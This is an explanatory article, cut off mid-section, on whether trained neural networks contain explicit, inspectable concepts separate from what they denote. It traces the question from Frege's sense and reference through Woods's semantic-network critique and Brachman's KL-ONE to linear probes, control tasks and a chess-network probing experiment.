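# Can learned models expose explicit, inspectable concepts separate from what they denote?

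## What is the difference between a concept and what it denotes?

Knowledge representation is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to store knowledge in a form that a program can reason with. Much of it rests on an old philosophical distinction between a concept and the things it applies to. For example, barking is something dogs do, not something the concept of a dog does. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Ronald Brachman argued that a system should hold each concept as a formal object with its own structure, separate from whatever it describes in the world.

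Most current AI systems are neural networks, and nobody writes concepts into them. Training adjusts a very large collection of numbers, example by example, until the network produces the right outputs. It is an open question whether a trained network contains anything that should be called a concept, and whether a person could find and read it. Stating the question properly takes vocabulary from both the philosophy of language and machine learning.

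### Extension and intension

The standard example comes from the logician Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" names a bright body seen before sunrise, and "the evening star" names one seen after sunset. Both are the planet Venus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* points out that someone learns something from hearing that the morning star is the evening star, but nothing from hearing that the morning star is the morning star. Since both statements equate Venus with itself, the two phrases must differ in something other than the planet they name.

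Both phrases have the planet as their denotation, or extension. They differ in intension, the content by which each phrase picks the planet out. For a general term such as "red", the extension is the set of all red things, and the intension is whatever it is to be red. Other authors use different names for the pair, the best known being Frege's "sense" and "reference". "Intension", spelled with an s, does not mean purpose.

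A rough test for whether intension matters is whether replacing a phrase with another that has the same denotation can make a true sentence false. "The morning star is visible near sunrise" stays true when "Venus" replaces "the morning star", but "George knows that the morning star is visible near sunrise" may not, because George may not know that the morning star is Venus.

The same is true of general concepts. In *Intensional entities*, Bealer uses the concepts of a creature with a heart and a creature with a kidney, which apply to exactly the same animals. Sets with the same members are identical, so the set of creatures with hearts is the set of creatures with kidneys, but nobody would call the two concepts identical. Bealer reports the standard view that a concept's content (its intension) determines the set of things it applies to (its extension), given how the world happens to be,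 but the set does not determine the content.

Some concepts have no instances. France has no king, so the extension of "present King of France" is empty, and so is the extension of "unicorn". If a concept were just its extension, these would be the same concept. Philosophers have disagreed about what such phrases mean, and *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) reviews the main positions. Frege allowed a phrase to have a sense but no reference. Bertrand Russell held much the same view in 1903, but from 1905 he treated "the present King of France" as having no meaning by itself, and "The present King of France is bald" as a false claim that there is exactly one such king and that he is bald. Russell's later analysis still needs the condition of being king of France now, which makes sense although nothing meets it, so the dispute leaves the distinction between a concept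 and its extension more or less intact.

Rudolf Carnap gave the most influential precise account of intensions in the 1940s. On his account, the intension of a predicate is the function that assigns to each possible state of the world the set of things to which the predicate applies in that state. "Human" and "featherless biped" apply to the same beings in the actual world, but in some other possible states they apply to different things, so they have different intensions.

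This works well unless two concepts apply to the same things in every possible state. A triangle has equal sides if and only if it has equal angles, so Carnap's function is the same for "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle". According to Bealer, most philosophers now accept that logically equivalent concepts can still be distinct. To distinguish these two, we have to look at how each is composed, one from sides and the other from angles. A machine also can't use a function over all possible worlds directly, because it has to store something finite.

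### Semantic networks, and what was wrong with them

Semantic networks were an early attempt at that finite something. A semantic network is a graph of nodes connected by links (or arcs). Sowa's *Semantic Networks* traces the name to Richard Richens, who in 1956 proposed a "semantic net" of "naked ideas" as an intermediate language for machine translation. A typical later network had a link from canary to bird and another from bird to animal. The bird node stored the fact that birds have feathers, and the animal node stored the fact that animals have skin. To find out whether a canary has skin, a program followed the two links up to the animal node.

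The psychologist Allan Collins and his colleague Ross Quillian timed people on questions of this kind and found that they took longer to answer the one about skin than the one about feathers, which fits the longer path. Woods (2010) describes the experiment in *What's in a Link*, a talk that looks back on his paper of the same name, but doubts the conclusion because other theories might predict the same delay.

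William Woods worked at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, and his original paper, Woods's *What's in a Link* (1975), is mostly a complaint. People drew nodes and links and labelled them with English words, and they hadn't said what the nodes and links meant. He asked his readers to consider entries like these:

```
JOHN
    HEIGHT    6 FEET
    HIT       MARY
```

The two lines have the same form, but the first gives an attribute and its value, while the second records a relation between two people, that John hit Mary. If the second line is read like the first, "the height of John is six feet" becomes "the hit of John is Mary", which is nonsense. Human readers make the distinction without noticing because they know English. A program has no such knowledge, so it can't tell the two links apart. One repair is to decide that every link stands for a relation, and that HEIGHT is short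 for "has a height equal to". Somebody has to write that decision down, and the program then has to treat every link accordingly.

Suppose we know only that John is taller than six feet. Many people would put "greater than 6 feet" at the end of his HEIGHT link, but that is a condition the value must meet, not a value. Now suppose we know that John is taller than Sue, but nobody has measured either of them. Woods concluded that the HEIGHT link must lead to a new node that stands for John's height, whatever it may be, with another node for Sue's height and a separate "greater than" link between them. These nodes represent intensions. Two people who turned out to be equally tall would still have two height nodes, just as the morning star and the evening star need two nodes and a separate statement that both denote one planet. Woods borrowed a remark from the philosopher W. V. Quine that if the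 two phrases had meant the same, the Babylonian who first discovered that the two stars were the same could have done so just by thinking about his words, without observations.

A node for John's height can have two kinds of links. One kind defines what the node represents, in this case John's height. The other makes a claim about it, such as that it exceeds Sue's, and the claim may be false. Woods called the first kind structural and the second assertional, and he thought existing networks constantly confused them. He gave the example of a node with one link to TELEPHONE and another to BLACK. The diagram doesn't show whether the node describes a black telephone or records that telephones are black. Brachman's formal concepts were largely a response to this problem.

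This confusion loses information in longer sentences, such as "The dog that bit the man had rabies." A common technique was to store two facts, that a dog bit the man and that a dog had rabies, with both facts sharing one dog node. But "The dog that had rabies bit the man" produces exactly the same network. The first sentence uses the bite to identify the dog and presents the rabies as new information, while the second does the reverse. The network doesn't record this difference.

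Woods concludes from cases like these that a network for human knowledge must be able to represent a proposition without implying that it is true, and a thing without implying that it exists. If someone says "I need a wrench", the network must have a node for what they need, even if there is no wrench. If someone asks whether a dog with rabies bit the man, the program needs a description of such a dog to look for one. Two nodes can also denote the same thing, as in the Venus example. One remedy he considered was to treat every node as a description by default, and to add an explicit statement of existence wherever a real object matches it.

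In the 2010 talk Woods told a story that makes the complaint vivid. Quillian had a semantic network running in the programming language LISP, and at one point he took the labels out and printed what was left. It was a giant nest of parentheses. Whatever readers had taken to be the content of the concepts had been in the English words all along. (This is perhaps a little strong, since the pattern of links was still there. But a pattern of links with no stated meaning fits a great many subjects equally well.)

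Woods also thought that what he called procedural semantics could supply the missing meaning. In his view, to know what "snow is white" means is to have a procedure that can decide whether it is true in a given situation. The procedure may sometimes fail to give an answer, but it is finite and connects a symbol to things in the world, which Carnap's function does only in theory.

### What a neural network has instead

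A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number. The unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and usually applies a simple function to the total. Training sets the weights. The list of numbers a layer produces for a particular input is its activation for that input. In a large model, the list runs to thousands of numbers. Here is an invented layer with three units, and its activations for five pictures.

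| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score along (1, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn by day | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Dog in a room | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Dog in a street at night | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Empty room | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Empty street at night | 2 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

No single unit separates the pictures with dogs from those without. Unit 1 is lower for the dog on the lawn than for the empty room, and each of the other two units also fails on some pair of pictures. But the three numbers also mark a point in three-dimensional space, where one can choose a direction, here the arrow from the origin towards (1, 2, 2). An activation is scored along this direction by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. For the dog in the room, the score is 1×3 + 2×3 + 2×0 = 9. All the pictures with a dog score 9, and the others score 0.

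The other two ingredients of the pictures also have directions, (2, 1, −2) for a room and (2, −2, 1) for night. Adding the dog direction to the room direction gives (3, 3, 0), the activation for a dog in a room. This is a distributed representation, in which each concept involves several units and each unit takes part in several concepts.

Language models represent words and pieces of words as lists of numbers of this kind. Schüle remarks that one of these vectors alone is "just a bunch of numbers" and becomes meaningful only through its relations to the other points in the space. The same word also gets different vectors in different contexts, so "play" has one vector in a sentence about children and another in a sentence about the theatre. Schüle cites work that found the information spread across the whole of BERT, an earlier language model, rather than held in one layer, although the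 more abstract concepts seemed to show up in later layers. This recalls Quillian's parentheses, except that a neural network never had the labels.

The toy example is easier than a real case because it builds the activations by adding up three chosen directions. With a trained network, one starts from the activations and has no guarantee that such directions exist. The example also has the same problem as Bealer's hearts and kidneys. A person gave the direction (1, 2, 2) the label "dog". Since none of the five pictures contains a cat, the direction could just as well stand for "four-legged animal" or "thing with fur", and the scores in the table would be identical.

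Suppose a network outputs "dog" for every picture of a dog and for no other picture. It gets the extension right. By the standards of procedural semantics, it arguably also has something like an intension, since it carries out a procedure that picks out dogs. But the procedure might use one set of weights for spaniels, another for greyhounds and a third for anything on a lead, connected only at the final unit that triggers the answer. An engineer has named that unit "dog", but an observer who examined it could learn only when the network answers "dog", not what makes something a dog for this network or whether dogs are a kind of animal. So a network can respond correctly to every dog without containing anything that an observer could read as the concept of a dog. Whether trained networks are like this has to be tested by experiment, since correct answers alone can't settle it.

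People want such a readable object for practical reasons. Suppose that most of the dogs in the training pictures wore collars, and the network learned to rely on the collar. Further tests will expose this only if someone thinks to include a dog without a collar or a cat with one, whereas an inspector who could read the content of the concept would find the collar in it. The inspector could then remove the collar from that one place, without collecting thousands of new pictures and retraining the network. Someone else could use the corrected concept to build "guide dog", or move it to another system. These benefits depend on the network using the object that the inspector reads. If the answers come from somewhere else in the weights, removing the collar changes nothing, and the inspector will wrongly believe that the network no longer relies on collars.

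## How did Brachman make concepts into formal objects?

The benefits of a readable concept are easiest to see in a system designed to have one. Brachman worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman, as Woods did, and his system KL-ONE (at first spelled KLONE) implemented the ideas in his doctoral dissertation. Brachman and Schmolze (1985), in *An Overview of the KL-ONE Knowledge Representation System*, date its first version to 1977. Other groups rewrote it in several programming languages, and people used it to understand English, configure computers and model office procedures.

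Woods had complained that the nodes and links of semantic networks had no stated meaning. Brachman responded by deciding what a concept node stands for, and then allowing only a small, fixed set of links for building one.

### A concept node is not a set of instances

In *What's in a Concept* (1977), Brachman argued against treating the nodes of a network as sets, as several networks of the 1970s did. In those networks, the node DOG stood for the set of all dogs, and a link from DOG to ANIMAL meant that the first set was part of the second. This approach had the advantage that people largely agree on what a set is. Maida and Shapiro (1982), in *Intensional Concepts in Propositional Semantic Networks*, quote Brachman as saying that networks represent "the intensions of natural language designators". A designator is a word or phrase that picks something out, such as "dog" or "the morning star".

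The creatures with hearts and kidneys show one problem with treating concepts as sets, and ordinary use of a knowledge base raises others. A set is defined by its members, so every newborn puppy gives us a different set of dogs, although nobody's concept of a dog has changed. Someone who configures computers has to describe machines that nobody has built yet. The set of each such machine is empty, so they would all be the same concept, as would the unicorn and the present King of France. A set also has no parts except its members. The set of all triangles doesn't include a description of their sides, so a program that has only the set can't decide whether a newly drawn figure belongs in it. This is probably the worst of the problems for AI, because a program needs concepts mainly to handle things it hasn't encountered before.

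Brachman therefore made each node stand for a description, with parts that a program can inspect. *Research in Natural Language Understanding* (Woods and Brachman, 1978) includes a summary of his next paper, which presents a notation for treating concepts as "formal representational objects". "Formal" means roughly that the program works on the object's parts and links and never has to refer to the things in the world that it describes.

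### Five levels of a network

In that next paper, *On the Epistemological Status of Semantic Networks* (1979), Brachman sorted a dozen years of networks into five levels by their primitives, the basic elements built into a notation. Guarino's *The Ontological Level* (2009) lists the primitives of each level in a table adapted from Brachman's. The last column below is an added illustration of what the link to Mary could mean at each level in a network for "John hit Mary".

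| Level | Primitives | The link to Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Implementational | Memory cells, pointers | The place in memory where the record for Mary begins |
| Logical | Propositions, predicates, functions, logical operators | The second argument of the predicate Hit |
| Epistemological | Concept types, structuring relations | What fills a role that belongs to the concept of hitting |
| Conceptual | Conceptual relations, primitive objects and actions | Whoever is affected by a basic action of applying force |
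| Linguistic | Linguistic terms | The object of the English verb "hit" |

A drawing of the network looks the same in all five cases. People can compare and test networks that keep to one level. But according to Brachman and Schmolze, most networks mixed two or more, which made it difficult even for their builders to explain what the program did with them. Suppose a program collects the properties of canaries by following every link up from CANARY. If one of these links is just a pointer to the next record in memory, the program will give canaries the properties of whatever is stored there.

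Guarino calls the epistemological level "the missing level". In the 1978 summary, Brachman claims that it was implicit in all earlier notations. Anyone who drew a link from CANARY to BIRD expected CANARY to inherit feathers. But nobody had written down what a node may inherit through such a link, or what happens when it needs a narrower version of something it inherits.

Brachman wanted the structure that a concept has whatever it is about. The logical level can't easily supply this. In predicate logic, Triangle and Polygon are unrelated symbols until someone adds the sentence that every triangle is a polygon. That sentence has the same form as "every telephone in this building is black", so the notation doesn't show that the first is part of what a triangle is while the second just happens to be true. The conceptual level has a different drawback, since its fixed stock of basic objects and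 actions commits the user to a view of what the world contains. Brachman and Schmolze describe their account as part of a theory of "the structure and limits of thought for a rational agent", rather than a theory of any particular domain.

That description is ambitious for a list of node and link types. KL-ONE shows that one can build concepts in this form and reason with them, but not that people's concepts have this form, let alone a trained network's.

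### What a Concept contains

KL-ONE calls its nodes Concepts, with a capital letter. A Concept has Roles, which cover what other notations called attributes, parts or slots, and it has structural conditions, which say how the things that fill the Roles must relate to each other. Woods (1983), in *What's Important about Knowledge Representation*, gives an example that looks roughly like this in words:

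```
ACTIVITY
    Time, Place, Participants

PURPOSIVE ACTIVITY, a kind of ACTIVITY
    Participants divide into Agent and Other Participants
    Goal

DRIVING TO WORK, a kind of PURPOSIVE ACTIVITY
    Goal must be GETTING TO WORK
    Destination must be a PLACE OF WORK
```

Each Concept lists only how it differs from its parents. DRIVING TO WORK inherits its Time from ACTIVITY. It also needs a structural condition requiring the place of work to be the destination of the getting-to-work goal. Without this condition, the description would fit someone who sets out for work and drives to the wrong office. A Concept can have several parents. Woods puts DRIVING TO WORK IN MASSACHUSETTS under both DRIVING TO WORK and DANGEROUS ACTIVITY, with physical harm as the risk.

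A lower Concept can change a Role only in a few permitted ways. Brachman's *Taxonomy, Descriptions, and Individuals in Natural Language Understanding* illustrates them with the officers of a company. Restriction narrows who may fill the Role or how many there may be, as in a kind of company with exactly three officers. Differentiation divides the Role into more specific ones, such as president and vice-president. An Individual Concept can also describe a single company and specify a particular person as its president. An Individual Concept is still a description, so "the morning star" and "the evening star" would each have their own.

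These rules define inheritance more strictly than the older networks did. In those networks, a reader who saw a link from VICE-PRESIDENT to OFFICER had to guess whether vice-presidents were a kind of officer, a part of an officer or people who reported to one. In KL-ONE, the link between the two Roles is a differentiation, so anything required of an officer is also required of a vice-president.

### Primitive and defined Concepts

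KL-ONE records which Concepts have complete definitions and which do not. In Brachman and Schmolze's example from plane geometry, POINT and LINE SEGMENT are primitive Concepts with no definition at all. POLYGON is also primitive, but it has a necessary condition, that a polygon has three or more sides and each side is a line segment. They define TRIANGLE as a polygon with exactly three sides.

The difference matters when we classify a new figure. If we already know that it is a polygon and has three sides, we can conclude that it is a triangle. If we know only that it has three sides and that they are line segments, it meets the stated condition for POLYGON but may still not be one, because the sides might not join up. We can use a primitive Concept's conditions to rule things out, but meeting those conditions isn't enough to show that something falls under the Concept.

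Most everyday concepts would have to be primitive, because Brachman and Schmolze accept the common assumption among philosophers that nobody can completely define a natural kind such as dog or lemon. KL-ONE can still record that cats are necessarily mammals, so a primitive Concept may contain a good deal of information without being a complete definition.

### Forming a description without claiming anything

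Brachman and Schmolze's example of a description is "a man from Betelgeuse". KL-ONE builds it from the Concepts for a man and for Betelgeuse, and the result is not a claim about any man or star, so it can't be true or false. The same goes for a second description, "the person giving the talk". To make a claim, someone has to state something further, such as that this person exists or that both descriptions apply to the same individual. The latter amounts to "the person giving the talk is a man from Betelgeuse", which can be true or false.

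The early version handled these statements with two devices. A Context is a setting in which claims hold, such as one person's beliefs. A Nexus is a point inside a Context, and all the Individual Concepts attached to it count as describing the same thing. One could attach the morning star and the evening star to a single Nexus in a Context for modern astronomy, and to two separate ones in a Context for a Babylonian who hasn't discovered that they are the same object. Neither step changes the two descriptions. Brachman adds that his 1979 language system did not yet use these devices, so at that stage they were a design he had not tested in practice.

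The design removes the ambiguity in Woods's node with links to TELEPHONE and BLACK, because a telephone whose colour is restricted to black is plainly a description. It handles the other reading less well. KL-ONE's statements cover only existence, sameness of the thing described, and identity between named individuals. They cannot express the general claim that telephones are black, which someone might believe without thinking that colour is part of what a telephone is. Brachman and Schmolze admit that this side of the language was poor, and say they had left it alone because predicate logic seemed adequate. KL-ONE never formally separated description from assertion, but its successor Krypton did so by using one component for terms and another for sentences.

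### How the classifier places a new description

One Concept subsumes another if every instance of the second must be an instance of the first, as POLYGON subsumes TRIANGLE. In the older networks, a program checked for subsumption by looking for a path of links, which existed only if someone had drawn it. KL-ONE has a classifier, a procedure that works out where a new description belongs, which is below every Concept that subsumes it and above every Concept that it subsumes.

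Brachman shows the classifier at work in a program that displayed parts of a grammar when a user asked for them in English. Part of that grammar consisted of "arcs" of several types, one of them called "push". When the user types a noun phrase about a push arc, the program goes through these steps:

1. It creates a new Concept and puts it directly under the general Concept for noun phrases.
2. It finds that the main noun is "arc". The new Concept now satisfies the definition of a noun phrase about arcs, so it moves down to that place.
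3. It finds that the modifier "push" is a word for a type of arc. The Concept moves down again, to noun phrases about arcs of a stated type.
4. It collects the rules of interpretation attached to all the Concepts above and uses them to work out what the phrase means.

The same hierarchy prevents some mistakes. In "book on AI", the words "on AI" look like a phrase of location, but the Concept for such phrases has a Role that only a word for a place can fill. "AI" is not a word for a place, so the program never builds that reading. In both cases the description determines the Concept's place in the hierarchy, which determines what the program does next. Woods compares such a hierarchy to a coat rack on which a system hangs advice to use whenever a situation fits.

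In KL-ONE, the links are supposed to follow from the descriptions, so a program can get subsumption wrong by an objective standard. Many earlier networks had no such standard because, as Brachman and Schmolze put it, their only semantics was "what the interpreter does".

The word "must" in the definition of subsumption rules out links that merely happen to hold. Every creature with a heart also has a kidney, but this is a fact about animals, and neither description mentions the other's organ. The classifier uses only definitions, so it would not place either Concept under the other. It would also fail to link equilateral and equiangular triangles, unless someone gave it a good deal of geometry. This is arguably a mistake, since every triangle of either kind must also be of the other. The classifier would miss the link because it keeps track of how each description is put together, which Carnap's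 function does not.

No KL-ONE function refers to the names of Concepts, which are there for the user's convenience. Brachman states this rule in a 1979 footnote and repeats it with Schmolze in 1985. If someone renamed TRIANGLE to BANANA, the classifier would put every figure in the same place as before.

### Networks that contain only intensions

Brachman's networks still allowed some operations that concerned the things themselves, which Maida and Shapiro wanted to exclude. In Maida and Shapiro's networks, every node stands for an intension, and the only way to mention an extension is to state that two intensions pick out the same thing in some world. They chose this design because they think a network models the beliefs of a thinking being rather than the world, which would require nodes for things. They concede that theirs was probably a minority view, since researchers in a survey that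 Brachman and Smith published in 1980 typically answered that they represented objects in the world.

Maida and Shapiro's main example, from the computer scientist John McCarthy, concerns telephone numbers. Suppose Mike and Mary have the same number. If Pat dialled Mike's number, then Pat also dialled Mary's, but Pat may know Mike's number without knowing Mary's. Maida and Shapiro use separate nodes for "Mike's telephone number" and "Mary's telephone number", and a third for the proposition that the two are the same number. The program may use that proposition to apply a fact about dialling one number to the other, but not a fact about knowing it.

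Merging two nodes on learning that they denote the same thing would save space, but the network could then no longer record that John doesn't know that the morning star is the evening star. Maida and Shapiro keep the nodes separate and accept an odd consequence, that the nodes in a network depend partly on the order in which it received its information. King George IV wondered whether the novelist Walter Scott wrote the anonymous novel *Waverley*. He had heard of Scott and had read or at least heard of the novel, so recording his question requires two nodes for one man.

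So far, Maida and Shapiro go further than Brachman in the same direction. Their larger disagreement with him is about definitions. Their networks contain assertions but no definitions, and what the network holds about a concept is the whole structure connected to its node. If the program learns that Mike has moved house, every concept connected to Mike strictly speaking changes a little. By contrast, a KL-ONE definition is local, so a reader can read all of it. Maida and Shapiro say that their networks tend to confuse who knows what unless someone adds special rules for the subject or structural information of the kind they left out.

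The local definition is more useful to someone inspecting a system, but not every concept layer needs one, because either design can keep concepts separate from their instances. In both designs, two concepts with the same instances stay separate, and the system needs an additional statement to connect them.

### Does structure give a concept its meaning?

The philosopher and computer scientist Nicola Guarino thinks that the epistemological level leaves out the most important thing. It fixes how a Concept is put together from other Concepts and Roles, but anyone can still decide what the basic Concepts and Roles mean. He asks how to represent a red apple. In logic, one says that something exists which is an apple and is red, and the two properties have equal standing. In a language like KL-ONE one has to choose between two structures:

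```
(an APPLE with Color red)
(a RED with Shape apple)
```

Both are well formed. The second sounds wrong, according to Guarino, because "apple" comes with a way of telling one apple from another and following the same apple over time, while "red" does not. We can count the apples in a bowl, but it isn't clear what it would mean to count the reds. Philosophers call properties like "apple" sortal. Guarino proposes adding an ontological level between the epistemological and conceptual levels. Its constructs would have formal rules about what they may stand for, so "red" in its ordinary meaning could not serve as a Concept.

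He finds a similar problem in the paper that introduced Krypton. The paper warns against asking the system how many kinds of rock there are, because every combination of attributes, such as "large grey igneous rock", counts as another node. But many people learned at school that there are three kinds: igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. Krypton gives "large rock" and "sedimentary rock" the same structure, with nothing to show that only the second is a kind of rock.

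Brachman and Schmolze's paper predates Guarino's objection but offers a reply to it. They intended the level to be neutral. It provides the means of building domain concepts, and the person who builds the knowledge base picks the basic ones to suit the inferences they need. One of Guarino's examples supports them. He imagines a painter who labels the reds on her palette "cherry red", "strawberry red" and "apple red". For her, "a red that is an apple" makes sense, and a language that forbade it would hinder her. Guarino accepts that the user must decide, but he wants the decision written into the representation, because otherwise only the engineer knows it.

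The reply fairly defends KL-ONE as a language, but it doesn't help someone who has to read a knowledge base that another person wrote. This reader can learn from the structure that a TRIANGLE is a POLYGON with three sides, and how POLYGON constrains its sides, but not that POLYGON has anything to do with polygons. With KL-ONE, the reader could at least ask the engineer what POLYGON was meant to represent, which isn't possible with a trained network because nobody made the corresponding choices.

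### Concepts that resist definition

Another objection is that geometry is too easy an example, because triangles have a definition, while most people know dogs by typical properties such as having four legs and barking. Brachman and Schmolze concede that KL-ONE has no direct way to record typical properties. Other systems of the period did, and they let a more specific entry cancel anything it inherited, so a three-legged dog was a dog with one property overridden. This looks closer to how people think, so perhaps every property of a concept should be cancellable, and KL-ONE's strict conditions are a mistake.

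In *I Lied about the Trees* (1985), Brachman argued that if every property can be cancelled, nothing is defined. Suppose that four legs, fur, barking and all the other properties of DOG are only defaults. Someone could then enter a goldfish as a dog that has no legs or fur, does not bark and breathes through gills, and the system could not rule the entry out.

The more technical part of his argument concerns descriptions made from other descriptions, such as "polygon with exactly three sides", whose meaning depends on its parts. If having exactly three sides is only typical of triangles, a four-sided figure may be an unusual triangle, so counting sides can neither rule out a figure nor establish that a three-sided polygon is a triangle. The classifier then has no definitions from which to compute the hierarchy, which again consists of whatever links someone chose to draw.

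This argument shows that a system can't work out subsumption from its concepts unless at least some of their parts hold without exception. It doesn't show that dogs have a definition, since a system could keep a few strict conditions for DOG and store the typical properties separately, as claims about dogs. Having some strict conditions seems a reasonable standard for learned concepts as well. It is fair to look in a neural network for some relations that constrain what falls under the concept, but not to demand a full definition of "dog", which nobody can give.

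### Five tests for an explicit concept layer

Brachman and Schmolze place KL-ONE within what the researcher Brian Smith called the knowledge representation hypothesis in 1982. Under this hypothesis, any intelligent machine will contain structural ingredients that outside observers naturally read as an account of what the machine knows. These ingredients must also play a "formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows this knowledge, whether or not anyone reads them that way.

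Smith's ingredients have to be readable and also produce the program's behaviour, and either condition can hold without the other. A comment in a computer program may explain in clear English how the program calculates tax, but deleting it doesn't change what the program does. The compiled version produces the behaviour, but it is a long list of machine instructions in which hardly anyone could find the tax rules.

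The hypothesis may well be false as a claim about every intelligent machine, and neural networks are the obvious candidates for a counterexample. But we can still use its two conditions to describe what a system needs to have explicit knowledge. The conditions need some adapting, because Smith was writing about beliefs, and concepts are the terms from which a system builds beliefs.

Names can also mislead people reading a program. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott mocked programmers who call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND and then believe that it understands. He suggested they call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince themselves, or anyone else, that G0034 does some part of understanding. The ban on names inside KL-ONE stops the program from relying on them, but readers still can.

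The following five tests combine these requirements. Neither Brachman nor Smith proposed them as a list, and others might divide them differently.

1. *Address.* An observer can locate the concept in the system and tell it apart from the others.
2. *Structure.* An observer can read its relations to other concepts from the system, including some that constrain what falls under it.
3. *Use.* The system's behaviour depends on the concept, so that changing it changes what the system does, in the way its content would lead one to expect.
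4. *Independence from denotation.* The system can form the concept without an instance and without asserting anything, and keeps it distinct from a concept that has the same instances.
5. *Independence from the label.* What the concept means does not rest on the name that an observer gave it.

The table applies them to KL-ONE's TRIANGLE and to the direction (1, 2, 2) from the invented three-unit layer. Every picture with a dog scored 9 on that direction, and every other picture scored 0.

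| Test | TRIANGLE in KL-ONE | The "dog" direction |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Passes: it has its own node | Passes: the direction is known |
| Structure | Passes: a polygon with exactly three sides | Fails: the three numbers don't relate dogs to animals, or to anything else |
| Use | Passes: the classifier places figures by it | Unknown: later layers may ignore the direction |
| Independence from denotation | Passes: it needs no triangle and no claim, and stays apart from "polygon with exactly three angles", which has the same instances | Unknown: five pictures can't separate it from a concept with the same instances |
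| Independence from the label | Passes in part | Fails so far: it could equally be "four-legged animal" |

The tests are meant to allow a direction to pass one and fail another. A direction that predicts dogs perfectly has an address, but it could still pass or fail each of the other four tests. The test for use needs particular care. If deleting a direction causes mistakes of every sort, the network depended on something there, but not necessarily on the concept of a dog. The errors should be about dogs and whatever the network infers from dogs.

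KL-ONE only partly passes the last test because of Guarino's objection. If all its names are replaced with McDermott's kind of code, TRIANGLE becomes "a G0012 with exactly three G0013s, each of them a G0014". The number and the form of the definition remain, but a reader would have to guess that the subject is geometry, since the same structure could describe a committee with exactly three members, each of them an employee. A neural network has an advantage here because it computes its activations from pictures or text. An observer who distrusts the label "dog" can show it a cat, a wolf and a toy dog, and see which of them score 9.

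## Can concepts be read from a trained network's activations?

To find a concept in a network's activations, researchers usually train a second model that takes the activations as input and predicts whether the concept applies, such as whether a picture shows a dog. If it predicts well, the activations must contain information about dogs. This doesn't show that the network has a concept of a dog, because the second model may have computed part of the answer itself, and the network may never use that information.

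### What a linear probe shows

The simplest model of this kind is a linear probe. It has one weight for each number in the activation, and it computes

```
p = σ(w · h + b)
```

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The product w · h is the score from the toy example. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number z into a number between 0 and 1, used here as the probability p that the picture shows a dog. Training adjusts w and b, but not the network itself, until p is high for the pictures with a dog and low for the others. In the toy layer, w = (1, 2, 2) and b = −4.5 give p ≈ 0.99 for the three pictures with a dog and p ≈ 0.01 for the two without.

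Researchers then test the probe on new pictures. A high score shows that one direction separates the dogs from everything else in the test set. The network therefore stores the information in a form the next layer could easily use, since each unit there also computes a weighted sum, but the score doesn't show that any unit uses that direction.

The new pictures are essential because a probe can fit meaningless labels. If we label each of the first four pictures in the toy table heads or tails by tossing a coin, some choice of w and b will fit all four labels, however the coins land. The probe can do this for four pictures because it has three units and a constant to work with, and a probe on a layer with thousands of units can do it for thousands of pictures.

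Testing a probe on new examples shows whether it has only memorized coin tosses, but doesn't always reveal memorization in language tasks. For example, a probe that labels each word in a text with its part of speech can do well by identifying the word and memorizing its usual label, because most words nearly always belong to the same part of speech. This also works on the test examples, since they contain many of the same common words.

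In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this, called a control task. They gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the network would not have learned to represent them, so a probe that predicts them accurately must have memorised them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In a hypothetical example, one probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on the random labels, while another scores 93% and 60%. The first is slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but the second has a selectivity of 33 points rather than 5, so it is much better evidence that the activations themselves distinguish parts of speech.

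Hewitt and Liang found that probes commonly used at the time often did well on the random labels too. A probe with several layers can memorise more than a linear one, which is a reason to prefer linear probes even when a larger probe scores higher.

### Observers of a chess network

An experiment on chess shows how hard it can be to interpret such scores. In *Neural Networks and Denotation*, Allen (2021) trained a network with three layers of 128 units to predict which piece a player would move next, using 633,586 positions from expert games. The network was right for 37% of new positions. Allen then trained "observer models" to use the network's activations to answer three questions that were not part of its training: whether white had a material advantage (more valuable pieces), whether white was in check, and whether white had too few pieces left to win.

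| Property | Share of positions | F1 from always answering "yes" | F1, linear observer | F1, convolutional observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material advantage | 76% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| White in check | 4.7% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Too few pieces to win | 0.06% | 0.0012 | 0.0014 | 0.13 |

F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if an observer finds most of the true cases and most of its "yes" answers are correct. Allen reports it because accuracy is misleading for rare properties. For example, an observer that always denies that white is in check is right 95% of the time. F1 can mislead when a property is common, because an observer that ignores the activations and always answers "yes" will score high. The third column gives that observer's score, calculated from the second column.

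The linear observers hardly improved on that. Allen also found that either of two units alone predicted material advantage with an F1 of 0.86, and concluded that a single unit can denote this property. This evidence is weak because an observer could get the same score without using the unit.

The convolutional observers, which are larger and can combine the activations in more complicated ways, did better. For material advantage they were right on 81% of the test positions, against 76% for always answering "yes", so the activations evidently contain some information about the pieces. But the activations may preserve only a rough record of where the pieces stand, from which the observer learned to add up their values. Allen recognises this possibility in general, noting that a full representation of an agent's surroundings would entail many facts, such as which paths are open, without representing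 them explicitly. One could test this by training the same observer on the activations of an untrained network, which also pass on a scrambled version of the board. If it did equally well there, the concept would come from the observer rather than the trained network. Allen doesn't report such a comparison.

The definitions also pose a problem. Allen identifies a property with its extension, so two properties that hold for the same inputs are one property. Brachman rejected this view of concepts, but probes tend to reintroduce it, whatever definition their builders prefer, because they learn from examples with yes-or-no labels. Two concepts that apply to the same examples produce the same labels, and therefore the same probe. If the examples are ordinary animals, a probe for creatures with hearts is also a probe for creatures with kidneys.

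### Changing the activation

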